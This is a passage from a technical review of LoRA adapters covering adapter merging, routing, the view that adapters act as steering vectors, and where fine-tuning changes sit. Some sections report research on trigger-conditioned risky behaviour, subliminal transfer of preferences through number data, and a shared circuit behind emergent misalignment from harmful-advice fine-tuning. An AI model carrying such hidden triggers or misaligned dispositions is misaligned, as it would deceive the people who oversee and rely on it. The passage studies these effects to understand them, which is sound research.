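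Summing was usually the best of the three methods. With all three sentiment adapters combined, it produced the requested sentiment in 85.7%, 87.4% and 83.1% of cases on the three models. Averaging the updates gave 81.0%, 79.8% and 81.3%, and averaging the factors gave 80.3%, 81.5% and 79.2%. The two kinds of averaging performed similarly, so summing's advantage here probably comes from keeping each adapter at full strength, not from avoiding cross terms. On topics, averaging the factors was clearly the worst method, at about 53% compared with about 64% for summing. However, the news adapter alone did better than any combination.

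The figures for factor averaging may be unreliable. On both Llama models, two different pairs of sentiment adapters have identical scores on five of the six test sets, even though each score is an average of three runs. These matches are unlikely to be a coincidence and may come from a mistake in the experiment or the table.

In the harder test, a text counted as a success only if it had both the requested sentiment and the requested topic. Random guessing would succeed in 12.5% of cases.

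| Percentage with both attributes right | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.2 | 20.0 | 20.4 |
| Better of the sentiment and topic adapters, used alone | 25.7 | 26.4 | 26.1 |
| Sum of the sentiment and topic adapters | 23.9 | 26.8 | 25.5 |
| Sum of all five separate adapters | 24.1 | 20.8 | 22.8 |

Combining two adapters did about as well as using one, so there is little sign that each contributed its own skill. This may be partly because neither adapter had trained on prompts that requested two attributes. But Mistral's performance fell even when the prompt requested only one. On a set of short academic openings, the sentiment adapter alone succeeded in 83.2% of cases, while the sum of the two adapters succeeded in 59.8%, slightly below the original model's 62.9%. The topic adapter's success rate fell only from 67.5% to 63.3% in the sum, so it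 kept most of its effect and almost completely overrode the sentiment adapter.

### Warm and concise at once

The experiment closest to personality is by Shen, Xia and colleagues (*Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, 2026). They trained four rank-32 adapters for Qwen3-4B. Two are opposite ends of a scale for voice (warm and impersonal), and two are opposite ends of a scale for depth (concise and thorough).

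Each adapter answered 6,400 real user requests, and a larger model critiqued each answer, for example by saying what to leave out. The original model then received the persona description and the critique, and the adapter learned to imitate that model's probabilities token by token. Training excluded answers that the larger model accepted. No adapter was trained to combine a voice with a depth.

Shen and colleagues compared three ways to combine a voice and a depth, using 100 requests that called for both. A judge model compared each combined answer with one from the original model prompted with both persona descriptions. Ties counted as half a win.

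| Rule for combining | Win rate against prompting | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, each adapter at full strength | 39% | 30% to 48% |
| Average, each at half strength | 50% | 42% to 59% |
| Tuned mixture that includes the opposite adapters | 70% | 62% to 78% |

Simply summing the adapters worked less well than writing two sentences in the prompt. The best rule uses all four adapters, even when a request needs only two. For a warm and concise answer, the warm and concise adapters each get a weight of 0.75, and the impersonal and thorough adapters each get −0.25. Stacking the factors combines the weighted adapters into a single adapter of rank 128, with no cross terms.

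The division of an adapter into a trait part t and a procedure part p, from the discussion of reversed adapters, suggests why this helps. Let warm be t₁ + p and impersonal −t₁ + p, and let concise be t₂ + p and thorough −t₂ + p. Then:

sum = t₁ + t₂ + 2p
average = ½t₁ + ½t₂ + p
tuned mixture = t₁ + t₂ + p

Only the tuned mixture has both traits at full strength without doubling whatever the training procedure adds. Shen and colleagues did not test this explanation. Their 70% is probably a little high, because they chose the voice strength for thorough answers using half of the same 100 requests. The strength they chose was a quarter of the one they used for concise answers.

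On new requests, they compared each mixture with the two adapters it was meant to combine. The figures cover the 222 requests for which the system identified the right pair.

| Requested pair | Win rate against the voice adapter alone | Win rate against the depth adapter alone |
|---|---|---|
| Warm and concise | 89% | 72% |
| Warm and thorough | 81% | 47% |
| Impersonal and concise | 51% | 53% |
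| Impersonal and thorough | 66% | 63% |

Two of the four mixtures clearly outperformed both of their component adapters. The warm and thorough mixture was no better than the thorough adapter alone, perhaps because the warm adapter was so weak. The impersonal and concise mixture gained almost nothing, which may be because a short answer already leaves no room for small talk or opinions. Shen and colleagues conclude that combining adapters helps most when their behaviours are complementary.

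These results suggest that some pairs of traits can coexist when the weights are tuned. The judge scored how well an answer fit a stated preference, but didn't score how much warmth or brevity each adapter contributed. In a related comparison between the whole system and persona prompts, the judge agreed with the majority of three human raters about 76% of the time.

### Choosing an adapter for each input

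Routing looks like a natural way to avoid these problems, because an adapter can't interfere with another if only one acts at a time. In *Adaptive Minds* (Shekar and Krishnan, 2026), the original model reads short descriptions of the available adapters and picks one for each query. With 30 adapters, it picked a suitable one for 98.3% of 60 test queries. Shekar and Krishnan also argue that routing leaves a record of which adapter contributed what, whereas merged weights mix the contributions.

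*LoRA on the Go* (2025) sets a weight for each adapter on each input, so that irrelevant adapters get almost no weight. It argues that destructive interference is not a dominant effect under this method, citing stable results across its benchmarks. When several adapters get substantial weight, their effects can still interact as in any other sum.

Routing suits tasks better than traits. A medical question rarely needs the programming adapter, but a user who asks for a warm and concise assistant needs both traits in the same reply, and choosing one adapter would ignore half the request. Shen and colleagues therefore still had to mix adapters after their router identified the two preferences.

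The router can also choose the wrong adapter. In one experiment, it chose the right persona or pair of personas for 426 of 499 requests. In a separate tutoring experiment, a router chose between an adapter that explains and one that asks questions, based on simulated pupils' replies. For pupils who preferred explanations, leaving the explaining adapter on worked better than routing. When a pupil's preference changed during the lesson, the router switched at its first opportunity in 39.8% of lessons, and in 338 of 1,000 it never selected the right adapter after the change.

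A routed assistant can also change its manner from one message to the next, which is useful when the user's needs change but is a problem for a persona that is supposed to stay the same. If the router sets a continuous weight for each adapter, every input can produce an untested mixture. Before release, a developer can measure the side effects of one fixed combination, but can test only a sample of the mixtures that such a router might produce.

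## What an adapter adds to the model's computation

Whether two adapters interfere depends on what each one reads from and writes to the residual stream. As in the two-layer example, a rank-one adapter reads its input x along a vector a and writes along a vector b, so it adds b(a·x) to the output of the matrix it modifies. The input can change only the size and sign of this addition. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), which is about image and video models, describes a rank-one adapter as "a steering vector whose weight depends on the input".

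An adapter of higher rank adds a sum of such terms, b₁(a₁·x) + b₂(a₂·x) + … *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) interprets the rows of A as conditions and the columns of B as the steering directions they switch on. Interpreting the terms one by one is risky, however. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) points out that BA equals (BM⁻¹)(MA) for any invertible matrix M, so the same update can be written with infinitely many sets of conditions and directions. At rank one, a and b are fixed apart from their scale and sign, but the single direction has to represent everything learned in fine-tuning, so it usually mixes several meanings.

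### When an adapter amounts to a steering vector

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, split an adapter's addition into two parts. If μ is the average input to the matrix, then

ΔWx = ΔWμ + ΔW(x − μ)

The first part is a constant, so it is a steering vector. The second part depends on how x differs from the average.

Suppose that a rank-one adapter's a·x averages 10 and stays between 9 and 11. The adapter then adds about 10b at every token, so a fixed vector could replace it. If instead a·x is 5 at one token in fifty and 0 at the rest, its average is 0.1, and adding 0.1b at every token would be a poor substitute for the adapter. According to the steering-vector account of LoRA, real adapters are mostly like the first case.

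Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, show how to convert an adapter into a vector and where the conversion goes wrong. They calculate how the model's activations begin to change as the adapter's strength increases from zero, then average that change over many inputs. One error arises because the change is not proportional to the strength, and their bound on this error grows with the square of the strength. The other arises because the adapter changes activations differently for different inputs. The conversion should therefore work best for weak adapters and for behaviour that varies little between situations.

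### Risky choices and a passage about Nelson

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) proposed the account to explain out-of-context reasoning, in which fine-tuned models can sometimes use what they learned in training to answer quite different kinds of questions. In one task, they trained Gemma 3 12B to always choose the risky option in a range of invented scenarios, or always the safe one. The training data never labelled the options as risky or safe. They then tested whether the model could identify its own attitude to risk.

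The experiments used rank-64 adapters on the feed-forward layers only. One version adapted three matrices in every layer, and the others adapted one matrix in a single layer. On the risk task, a single adapter placed between about layers 20 and 30 did as well as the full set, with the best results near layer 22.

In another task, the model learned to predict the outputs of a function identified only by a code name, then had to describe the function. In a third, it learned distances and directions from an unnamed city, then had to name the city. With adapters in all layers, the model almost completely failed both tests. With a single adapter, it did well on the functions task and had some success with the cities. Wang and colleagues attribute this improvement to less overfitting.

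They recorded a single-layer adapter's output at the last 20 tokens of a training example and the last 20 tokens of a passage, unrelated to any of the tasks, about Nelson's pursuit of the French and Spanish fleet. For each task, nearly every pair of the 40 output vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 in absolute value.

A rank-one adapter would guarantee this result, because everything it adds lies along b. At rank 64 the result is informative, because the adapter could have used 64 independent directions and mostly used one. However, it doesn't show that the adapter always adds the same vector. The additions could still differ in length, and some could point in opposite directions, which taking the absolute value would hide.

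Part of the agreement may also be unrelated to training. Gröger and colleagues compared the change an adapter makes to each input's activations with its average change across inputs. For trained rank-8 adapters, the mean cosine similarity was 0.91 on question-answering and classification tasks and 0.84 on behaviours such as talking like a pirate. Adapters with random weights reached 0.84 and 0.66 respectively, probably because a model's activations have a lot in common across texts, so almost any matrix turns them into similar outputs.

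### Replacing the adapter with a vector

A better test is to replace the adapter with a fixed vector and see whether the effect remains. Wang and colleagues extracted a vector either by averaging the adapter's outputs, after scaling each to length one, or by taking their first principal component, the direction that best summarises them. They set the vector's length from the adapter's average output along that direction. On the function 3x + 2, the extracted vectors reproduced the effect in early layers, but less fully and less reliably than the adapter did.

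The researchers also trained steering vectors from scratch, without an adapter. On the risk, function and city tasks, these did as well as the adapters or better. The researchers added the risk vector only at the last token before the answer, and the function and city vectors only at the code name. They therefore chose where each vector acted, whereas an adapter has to work that out from its input.

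Wang and colleagues tried to interpret the extracted vectors by finding the words whose output directions each vector most resembles. For the model trained to be safe, the top ten included "cautious", "lowering" and "reductions", several words for "reduce" in other languages, and "clarinet". The closest matches for the Tokyo vector were all unrelated fragments.

### Different vectors from the same training

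Wang and colleagues repeated the training on the functions task with different random seeds (the numbers that determine the random starting point and the order of the data), and the resulting vectors had little similarity to one another. Training therefore does not simply find one direction that the model has for each concept. They also computed an obvious candidate for the right vector by subtracting the model's average activation on the code name from its average activation on the function's real name. The trained vectors had very little similarity to this candidate.

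Several different vectors may therefore produce the same behaviour. Gröger and colleagues trained vectors for nine behaviours with three seeds each and tested points along the straight line between pairs of them. Even the worst point on the line kept a median of 99% of the effect. They could also rotate a trained vector by up to 34° and keep at least 90% of its effect, but only by up to 13° when rotating towards another trait's vector. Their behaviours did not include Wang and colleagues' functions, so this may not explain those differences. Having several effective vectors would also fit the earlier finding that adapters for the same trait can have weights that look unrelated.

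### A constant vector with a conditional effect

In a fourth task, Wang and colleagues trained the model to make risky choices only when a trigger appeared in the prompt, and safe choices otherwise. A constant vector, always added at the last token, learned this almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind, even though the task seems like one that no constant vector could learn.

The rest of the model makes the behaviour depend on the trigger. When an attention layer processes the last token, it forms a query from that token's activation, and the query determines which earlier tokens the layer draws information from. The added vector changes the query, which may then match the trigger and bring in information that favours the risky option, but only if the trigger is present. Wang and colleagues tested this by restoring the original model's queries at the last token in every layer, and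 the triggered behaviour stopped working. They call the evidence for this explanation preliminary.

The out-of-context test for this task was to report that the trigger existed. The model failed it with either the adapters or the vectors, and did worse than the original model, so the experiment is not an example of out-of-context reasoning. It shows, however, that conditional behaviour doesn't require a conditional adapter. A trait that appears only in some conversations could come from a vector that the adapter adds in all of them.

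### Models that describe their own training

In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested the account on larger models and more tasks. They define behavioural self-awareness as a model's ability to describe a habit it was trained into, without having been trained to describe it. The tasks were risky economic choices, code with security flaws, and a game in which the model tries to make the user say a secret word ("ring" or "spring"). They compared rank-32 adapters on every layer with one rank-one adapter on one matrix, then replaced the rank-one adapter with a vector. The figures are the share of answers that counted as self-aware.

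| What they added to the model | Risky choices | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-32 adapters, all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| One rank-one adapter | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Vector extracted from that adapter | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Vector trained directly | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

Because the adapter has rank one, everything it adds lies along a single direction. Using the extracted vector tests whether the strength of these additions needs to vary with the input, and the small losses suggest that it mostly does not.

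The questions limit what "self-aware" can mean here. For example, a vector that only made the word "risk" more likely would be enough to pass "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?", which must be answered in one word.

Bozoukov and colleagues also looked for a general self-awareness direction by training the same model separately on risky choices and on insecure code. The resulting vectors were almost unrelated, with cosines between −0.27 and 0.19. With one task's vector applied, the model gave self-aware answers to the other task's questions only 10% to 22% of the time. The vectors therefore do not encode a shared ability to introspect. A simpler explanation is that each vector represents its own topic, such as risk, and affects both what the model chooses and how it describes itself.

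### The largest test, which includes personas

Gröger and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters for 18 models on 17 tasks and 9 behaviours. Four of the behaviours are traits: answering in French, as a pirate, as a grumpy critic, and in bullet points. Three are transformations, such as repeating the input, and two are arbitrary maps, such as a table that assigns a word to each letter. They then kept only the constant part of each adapter, or removed only that part.

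| Type of training | Gain kept by the constant part alone | Gain kept without the constant part |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 85% | 61% |
| Traits | 88% | 33% |
| Transformations | 92% | 57% |
| Arbitrary maps | 74% | 26% |

For traits, the constant part produces most of the adapter's effect, and removing it eliminates most of that effect. The figures in the last column are less conclusive for tasks. Two other ways of removing the constant part kept 75% and 84% of the gain, so either part of the adapter can produce much of the gain on its own.

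Next, they trained only a constant vector for each layer, which they call a shift adapter. On the 17 tasks, it reached an average accuracy of 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for a rank-8 LoRA and 62.0% for the original models. On a model with 1.5 billion weights, the shift adapter has about 40,000 trained parameters and the LoRA has 9.2 million.

These trained vectors differ greatly from the steering vectors that researchers usually compute by subtracting average activations. On the four traits, the trained vectors scored 0.45 and the best of three extraction methods scored 0.20. This score measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, which favours a vector trained to imitate such answers. But the gap on Gemma-2-2B was even larger, at 0.87 to 0.21, on AxBench, a separate benchmark with its own judge. An adapter can act much like a steering vector, but subtracting averages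 doesn't find the right one, which may help explain why steering did worse than adapters in Maiya and colleagues' tests of whole personas.

This account also applies to combining adapters. In the two-layer example, the second adapter interfered because its output depended on what the first had added. An adapter that adds a truly constant vector can't interfere in that way. But a trait adapter's output is only approximately constant, and only on inputs like those the researchers measured. Another adapter changes those inputs, so an output that was steady when the trait adapter ran alone may start to vary.

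### Reasoning adapters that change from token to token

Mathematical reasoning fits the account less well. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained a rank-one adapter for every attention and feed-forward matrix of Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, using 1,000 worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. On three benchmarks, the adapters together achieved 73% to 90% of the improvement from full fine-tuning. Accuracy on competition problems rose from 23% to 50%, compared with 60% with full fine-tuning.

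A rank-one adapter's reading a·x is a single number, so 448 adapted matrices give 448 readings at every token. Ward and colleagues recorded these readings and had a language model describe the text that produced the highest ones. One reading rises at the word "Wait" and the punctuation around it, another at single-letter variables and exponents, and another at the position numbers in molecule names. The language model judged 22% of the 448 readings to have one clear meaning, about the same share as for the original model's neurons.

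This looks like the second case in the numerical example, in which the adapter does little at most tokens and a lot at a few. Ward and colleagues found that the components matter by switching them off, but this does not show that the variation in their readings matters. Fixing each reading at its average and repeating the benchmarks would test that. They also used the adapter's directions as steering vectors, with inconclusive results. The vectors had little noticeable effect until they were more than 50 times as strong as normal activations, and the model then tended to keep going back over its work.

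Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, to train either one constant vector per layer, a rank-4 LoRA, or all the weights. The percentages below are for models trained and tested on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Original | One vector per layer | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
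|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6 | 73.8 | 76.5 | 78.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3 | 79.9 | 85.4 | 86.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 | 70.4 | 74.2 | 76.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0 | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.2 |

Constant vectors therefore produce most of the improvement. Some of it is probably just formatting. A correct answer counted only if the model put it in a box, which may be why two models start near zero. LoRA beat the vectors in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, training set and test set. The largest gap was seven points, for Llama-3.1-8B trained on harder problems and tested on GSM8K. Each test had only 500 problems, so the smaller gaps may be noise. Sinii and colleagues conclude that LoRA has finer control over what it adds to the residual stream, which fits the larger gaps. They also write that LoRA always closes the gap between the vectors and full fine-tuning, but in several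 cases it only narrows it.

These results are compatible with the much closer match that Gröger and colleagues found. Most of their tasks need only a short answer, such as the right option in a multiple-choice question, while a long solution requires different computations at different steps. On six of the short-answer tasks, an adapter kept 83% of its gain when it was on only while the model processed the question, and 12% when it was on only while the model generated the answer.

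A trait such as warmth is closer to the first kind of task, since the model should be warm throughout a reply. A role can be closer to the second. A tutor, for example, has to notice a mistake, ask about it and then wait, so an adapter for tutoring may need to vary what it adds during the conversation.

### Why training on similar examples gives a constant shift

The training data may explain why a constant vector is so often enough. Minder, Dumas and colleagues looked for the effects of fine-tuning in text unrelated to it (*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, 2025). They compared 33 fine-tuned models with their originals on the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts, and averaged the difference in activations at a middle layer. They then added this average difference to the fine-tuned model's activations to exaggerate the effects of training.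 With the difference added, a model trained to love cats responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist by offering a cat-themed coffee.

An AI agent with access to the differences worked out the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models succeeded for 39%, even with 50 questions.

Minder and colleagues think that this constant shift is a form of overfitting. When every training example is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by always representing cakes, whatever the text. To test this on three small models, they replaced the fine-tuned activations along the shift's direction with the original model's. All three models became worse at predicting their training text, but two became better at predicting ordinary text, which suggests that the shift had worsened their predictions outside the training topic.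 The third, Gemma 3 1B, did not improve on ordinary text, perhaps because fine-tuning had changed its activations so much that any replacement would disrupt it.

Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the shift. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training examples clearly reduced it, and adding two for every example brought the steered output close to normal. The mixing also made the models, particularly Llama 3.2 1B, learn the intended facts less well. Broad training, such as turning a base model into a chat assistant, left little or no detectable trace.

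Trait adapters are trained on the kind of data that should produce a constant shift. For example, all 12,000 self-description transcripts for one of Maiya and colleagues' personas are in the same character. Adding ordinary conversation to the training data might make such an adapter affect unrelated text less, but it might also weaken the persona.

### How the effect grows with strength

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, treat adapters and steering vectors as two versions of one operation. At strength m, an adapter adds m·BAh to a layer's output, where h is the layer's input, and a steering vector adds m·v. To compare their effects, Xu and colleagues take a pair of answers to the same question, one that shows the trait and one that shows its opposite, and calculate

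preference = log [ P(answer with the trait) / P(answer with its opposite) ]

They also measure what they call utility, which depends on the total probability of the two answers. If the model starts to produce nonsense, both answers become unlikely and utility falls, even if the preference between them stays the same.

They tested both methods on questions about psychopathy, power-seeking and ten other concepts, using Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. The curves had similar shapes. Preference rose roughly in proportion to m at first, then more slowly, and finally levelled off. Utility was highest near m = 0 and fell as m moved away from zero in either direction. This offers an explanation for why, in Baines and colleagues' experiments, a moderate multiplier strengthened the trait but a large one made the model talkie give only a four-word answer.

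However, similar curves are weak support for the steering-vector account. An adapter whose additions varied a lot from token to token could also have an effect that rises and then levels off, and any change to a model's activations will make its text worse if it is strong enough.

### Three premises and what would refute them

Wang and colleagues call their explanation a "fuzzy hypothesis". For a trait adapter, it has three parts: the original model already represents the trait, the adapter strengthens that representation, and circuits (groups of model components that work together) that use the representation spread the effect to other behaviour. Each part could be false while the others are true.

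#### The model already represents the trait

A constant vector can teach a model something it did not already know, so producing a skill this way does not prove that the model already had it. Gröger and colleagues found that a constant vector in each layer learned the arbitrary table of letters and words as well as LoRA did, though no model could have known the table in advance. They therefore require a stronger sign that the capacity was already there, namely that the vector also works on inputs unlike any it trained on. Sinii and colleagues do infer from a vector's success that the model could already reason, but they openly call it a "working assumption" that a vector can only amplify what is there.

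Their tests on partly trained models provide better evidence. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, a LoRA could make OLMo-2-7B write in at least 40 of 42 non-Latin scripts, while a constant vector could make it write in only 7 or 8. After 105 billion tokens, the two methods worked about equally well. It seems that a constant vector is enough once the model has learned the scripts, and that before then an adapter needs to do something more complicated.

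Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found a similar pattern with preferences. They instructed a model to love a certain animal, had it write lists of numbers, and then trained a copy of the model on the numbers alone. The copy often came to prefer the animal too. Across 16 animals, the better a steering vector could produce the preference, the more of it the copy tended to learn (a correlation of 0.75). The preference didn't transfer at all for the four animals, such as the giraffe, for which steering never worked.

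Some evidence, however, suggests that adapters create new features. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into a large set of recurring features. An autoencoder trained on the original model reconstructed the adapters' contributions badly, and the adapters' features were at a wide angle to the original ones at every rank. Another possible explanation is that the autoencoder missed features that the original model already had.

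A decisive test of the first premise would use a trait that the original training data could not have taught. If a constant vector trained on a few examples of the trait made the model show it in quite different situations, the premise would be wrong. A practical way to run this test would be on an early checkpoint, saved before the model can recognise the trait in text.

#### The adapter raises that representation

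The second premise requires the adapter's addition to be roughly constant and to point towards the model's own representation of the trait. Gröger and colleagues' results support the claim that the addition is roughly constant for simple traits. The evidence on its direction is mixed. In the experiments with animals, the copy learned a direction close to the one that the instruction produced in the teacher, and undoing the change along that direction removed more than half of the learned preference. In the functions task, however, the trained vectors hardly resembled the difference between the real name and the code name.

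A constant addition could also be what earlier sections called p, the part that the training procedure adds to every adapter, rather than the trait. The persona-curvature project's shared direction, which makes a model talk about itself in the first person, may be an example. A researcher who extracts a vector from a high-extraversion adapter should therefore subtract a control adapter's vector from it before calling the result extraversion.

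It would count against the premise if the trait disappeared when every reading a·x was held at its average. It would also count against the premise if the adapter's average addition, minus the control's, were unrelated to the change that a prompt for the same trait makes, and if undoing the prompt's change in the adapted model left the trait intact. Both of these last two conditions are needed because different vectors can have the same effect.

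#### Existing circuits spread the effect

The third premise explains why training on choices between lotteries can change how a model describes itself. If some components use the representation of risk to make choices and others use it to answer questions about risk, raising that representation affects both the choices and the answers. The trigger experiment is the most direct evidence that existing components can turn a constant vector into a more complex behaviour, because restoring the original attention queries stopped it.

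The vectors for risky choices had little effect on answers to questions about insecure code, although a person might see both as reckless. A vector may also contain several separate effects, one that favours the word "risk" in the output and another that changes the choices. Training could produce them together without any shared representation.

A researcher could distinguish these explanations by splitting the vector into components and adding them one at a time. If one component changed the model's choices and another changed its self-description, the premise would be wrong for that behaviour. If no way of splitting the vector separated the two effects, the premise would be more credible.

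Baines and colleagues found that lowering agreeableness increased harmful compliance. How to contain this side effect depends on its cause. If refusal depends on the same representation as agreeableness, even an adapter that directly changes only agreeableness will affect refusals, and the only remedies are to change the components that connect the two or to compensate with another adapter. If the adapter instead contains a separate change that increases compliance, better training data could remove it.

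## Where the weight changes sit, and whether that location can be edited

If an adapter that lowers agreeableness also contains a separate change that makes the model comply with harmful requests, someone might be able to find that change and delete it. This would only work if the change has a location, and "location" can mean at least four things:

- where fine-tuning changed the weights most
- where the change has a causal effect on behaviour
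- where an observer can read which trait the training installed
- where an edit would alter the trait most effectively, with the least damage

Researchers who measure one of these sometimes draw conclusions about another, so it helps to see how they can come apart.

### Ablation and patching in a three-part model

Suppose a model has three components, M, P and Q, which run in that order, and that its warmth is the sum of what P and Q write to the residual stream. P always writes 3. M writes a number that doesn't count towards warmth, but Q reads that number and writes twice its value. In the original model, M writes 1, so Q writes 2 and the warmth is 5. If an adapter changes M's weights so that M writes 3, Q writes 6 and the warmth rises to 9.

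Ablation removes a component's output, often by setting it to zero, to see how the behaviour changes. Activation patching replaces the output with one recorded in a different run. For an adapter, the natural replacement is the same component's output in the original model on the same text.

| Component | Did the adapter change its weights? | Warmth with its output set to zero | Warmth with its original output restored |
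|---|---|---|---|
| M | Yes | 3 | 5 |
| P | No | 6 | 9 |
| Q | No | 3 | 5 |

Ablating P lowers the warmth by 3, although P is unrelated to the adapter. Ablation finds everything the behaviour depends on, including what the original model already did. Restoring the original outputs is more informative, because it changes nothing at P and undoes the adapter's whole effect at M or Q.

Patching still can't show which weights changed, because Q gives the same result as M. The matching results also make percentages hard to interpret. M and Q each account for all 4 points of the increase, so a chart that gave each of them "50% of the effect" would wrongly split the increase between them.

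### The size of a weight change

Whoever trains an adapter partly decides where its weight changes sit by choosing which matrices to adapt. In *Memorization*, Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025) adapted seven matrices in each of the 80 blocks of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. They trained the model to continue passages from books, which undid some of the earlier training that had stopped it from reciting memorised text. They trace this to changes in a tiny fraction of the weights, mostly in the lower blocks, and infer that the lower layers play a central role. This finding about memorised books may not hold for personality. A large weight change also need not have a large effect, because later layers may not use the direction it writes to.

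Training a whole model instead of an adapter changes weights throughout the model. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* compares models from four families before and after the training that turns them into chat or programming assistants. The average cosine similarity between old and new blocks of weights was above 0.99, but every weight matrix and vector had changed, so knowing that a matrix changed doesn't help locate the weights behind a particular behaviour.

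An adapter's two factors, A and B, may also change by very different amounts. According to *Weight-space geometry*, an index of the persona-curvature project's working notes, A moved by only about 1.5% of its size when the project trained its 134 first-stage trait adapters, and nearly all the learning was in B. The adapters' input directions therefore stayed close to their random starting values, and training mostly changed the output directions. This would help explain why a second starting point gave such different weights for the same traits.

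### Causal effects in an instruction-following adapter

Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, looked for the causal location of adapters that teach a model to follow instructions. They trained rank-8 adapters for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with 24 layers, on four datasets: English instructions, Chinese instructions, programming tasks and dialogue. None of these datasets was about personality. In each layer they intervened on the output of the attention block or the feed-forward block, and recorded how much the probability of the model's preferred next token changed. (They call their method path patching. That term usually means following an effect along one connection between two components, but most of the interventions they describe act on whole blocks.)

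The feed-forward blocks accounted for 58.4% of the measured effect and the attention blocks for 41.6%, even though Zuo and colleagues had put adapters only on matrices inside the attention blocks. Like Q in the example, the feed-forward blocks kept the same weights but processed the output of the adapted attention blocks.

However, the 58.4% may have little to do with LoRA. On the three datasets where Zuo and colleagues give a comparison, the feed-forward share was already 56% to 60% with no adapter attached. In a second experiment, they restored outputs from the unadapted model, as in the last column of the table above, and the share was 62% to 64%. This difference of four to six points is hard to interpret. Restoring an unadapted model's own output would change nothing, so the figure for the unadapted model must come from a different kind of intervention.

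The researchers' comparison of layers is more useful. For each dataset, they listed the seven layers with the largest effects. They then measured the overlap between each pair of lists by dividing the number of layers in both by the number in either. The overlap averaged 39.5%, compared with about 18% for random lists. It was 75% between English and Chinese instructions and 27% between English instructions and programming. Only the first three layers appeared in all four lists. If different kinds of instruction depend on different layers, the layers identified for one personality trait may not be the ones that matter for another, and those identified for instructions may not matter for personality.

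### Attention heads that control a persona

Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, studied personas, but without adapters. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct system prompts for six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser" (chronically helpless). They calculated a persona vector for each point in the network by comparing activations under persona prompts and neutral prompts.

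In Qwen, the direction of this vector in the residual stream changed gradually until attention layer 20, turned sharply there, and changed little after that. In Llama, the sharp turn came at layer 14. An attention layer sums the outputs of many heads that work in parallel, so Izawa and colleagues measured how much each head contributed to the layer's persona vector. In each model, the same three heads, which they call style modulation heads, contributed strongly for all six personas.

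To test whether Qwen's persona depends on such heads, they kept the persona prompt in place and set the outputs of high-scoring heads to zero, first in layer 20, then in layers 15 and 19. The persona faded sharply, but the text remained coherent and accuracy on the MMLU exam benchmark held steady. Ablating random heads did not make the persona fade in this way.

This is good evidence that a fairly small number of heads matters for a prompted persona. The claim that only three heads govern it is too strong, because the ablation covered three layers. The relevant heads also seem to be more spread out in larger models. Izawa and colleagues found them in several layers of Gemma-3-12B-IT and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model.

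It is less clear whether a trait adapter would depend on the same heads. The heads might carry information from the system prompt to the reply, and a model with a trait adapter runs without a persona prompt. Izawa and colleagues found some evidence against this explanation, since adding the persona vector at these heads produced the persona even under a neutral prompt. But that result shows the heads are an effective place to add a signal, and an adapter could add its signal elsewhere. Baines and colleagues' agreeableness adapters run on the same Llama model, so someone could test this by attaching one, restoring the original outputs of the three heads, and measuring how much of the trait remains.

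*Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks* claims that an ordinary model's parameters already contain subnetworks specialised for different personas. If so, a prompt and an adapter might use the same subnetworks, but the claim is about models not fine-tuned for a persona.

### A shared circuit in three misaligned models

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) is the closest study to a causal map of a trait adapter. It examines emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad example gives harmful answers on many subjects. Misalignment is not a Big Five trait, but it is a broad disposition, and here adapters produced it. Haseeb and Tahir trained three rank-32 adapters for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. The three models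 gave misaligned answers to 27% to 35% of questions outside those subjects.

For each model, Haseeb and Tahir calculated a misalignment direction from aligned and misaligned answers to the same 50 questions. They then replaced the output of one attention head at a time in the original model with the corresponding output from the fine-tuned model. They ranked the heads by how far each replacement moved the activations at layer 23 towards the misalignment direction. Of the 368 candidate heads, three ranked in the top five for all three models.

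A high rank shows only that a head moves an internal direction, so the study also tested behaviour. While each fine-tuned model generated answers, the outputs of its five highest-ranked heads were replaced with those of the original model. As a control, the study did the same with ten random sets of heads from the same layers. The figures are percentages of misaligned answers.

| Training data | Full adapter | Top five heads restored | Random heads restored |
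|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
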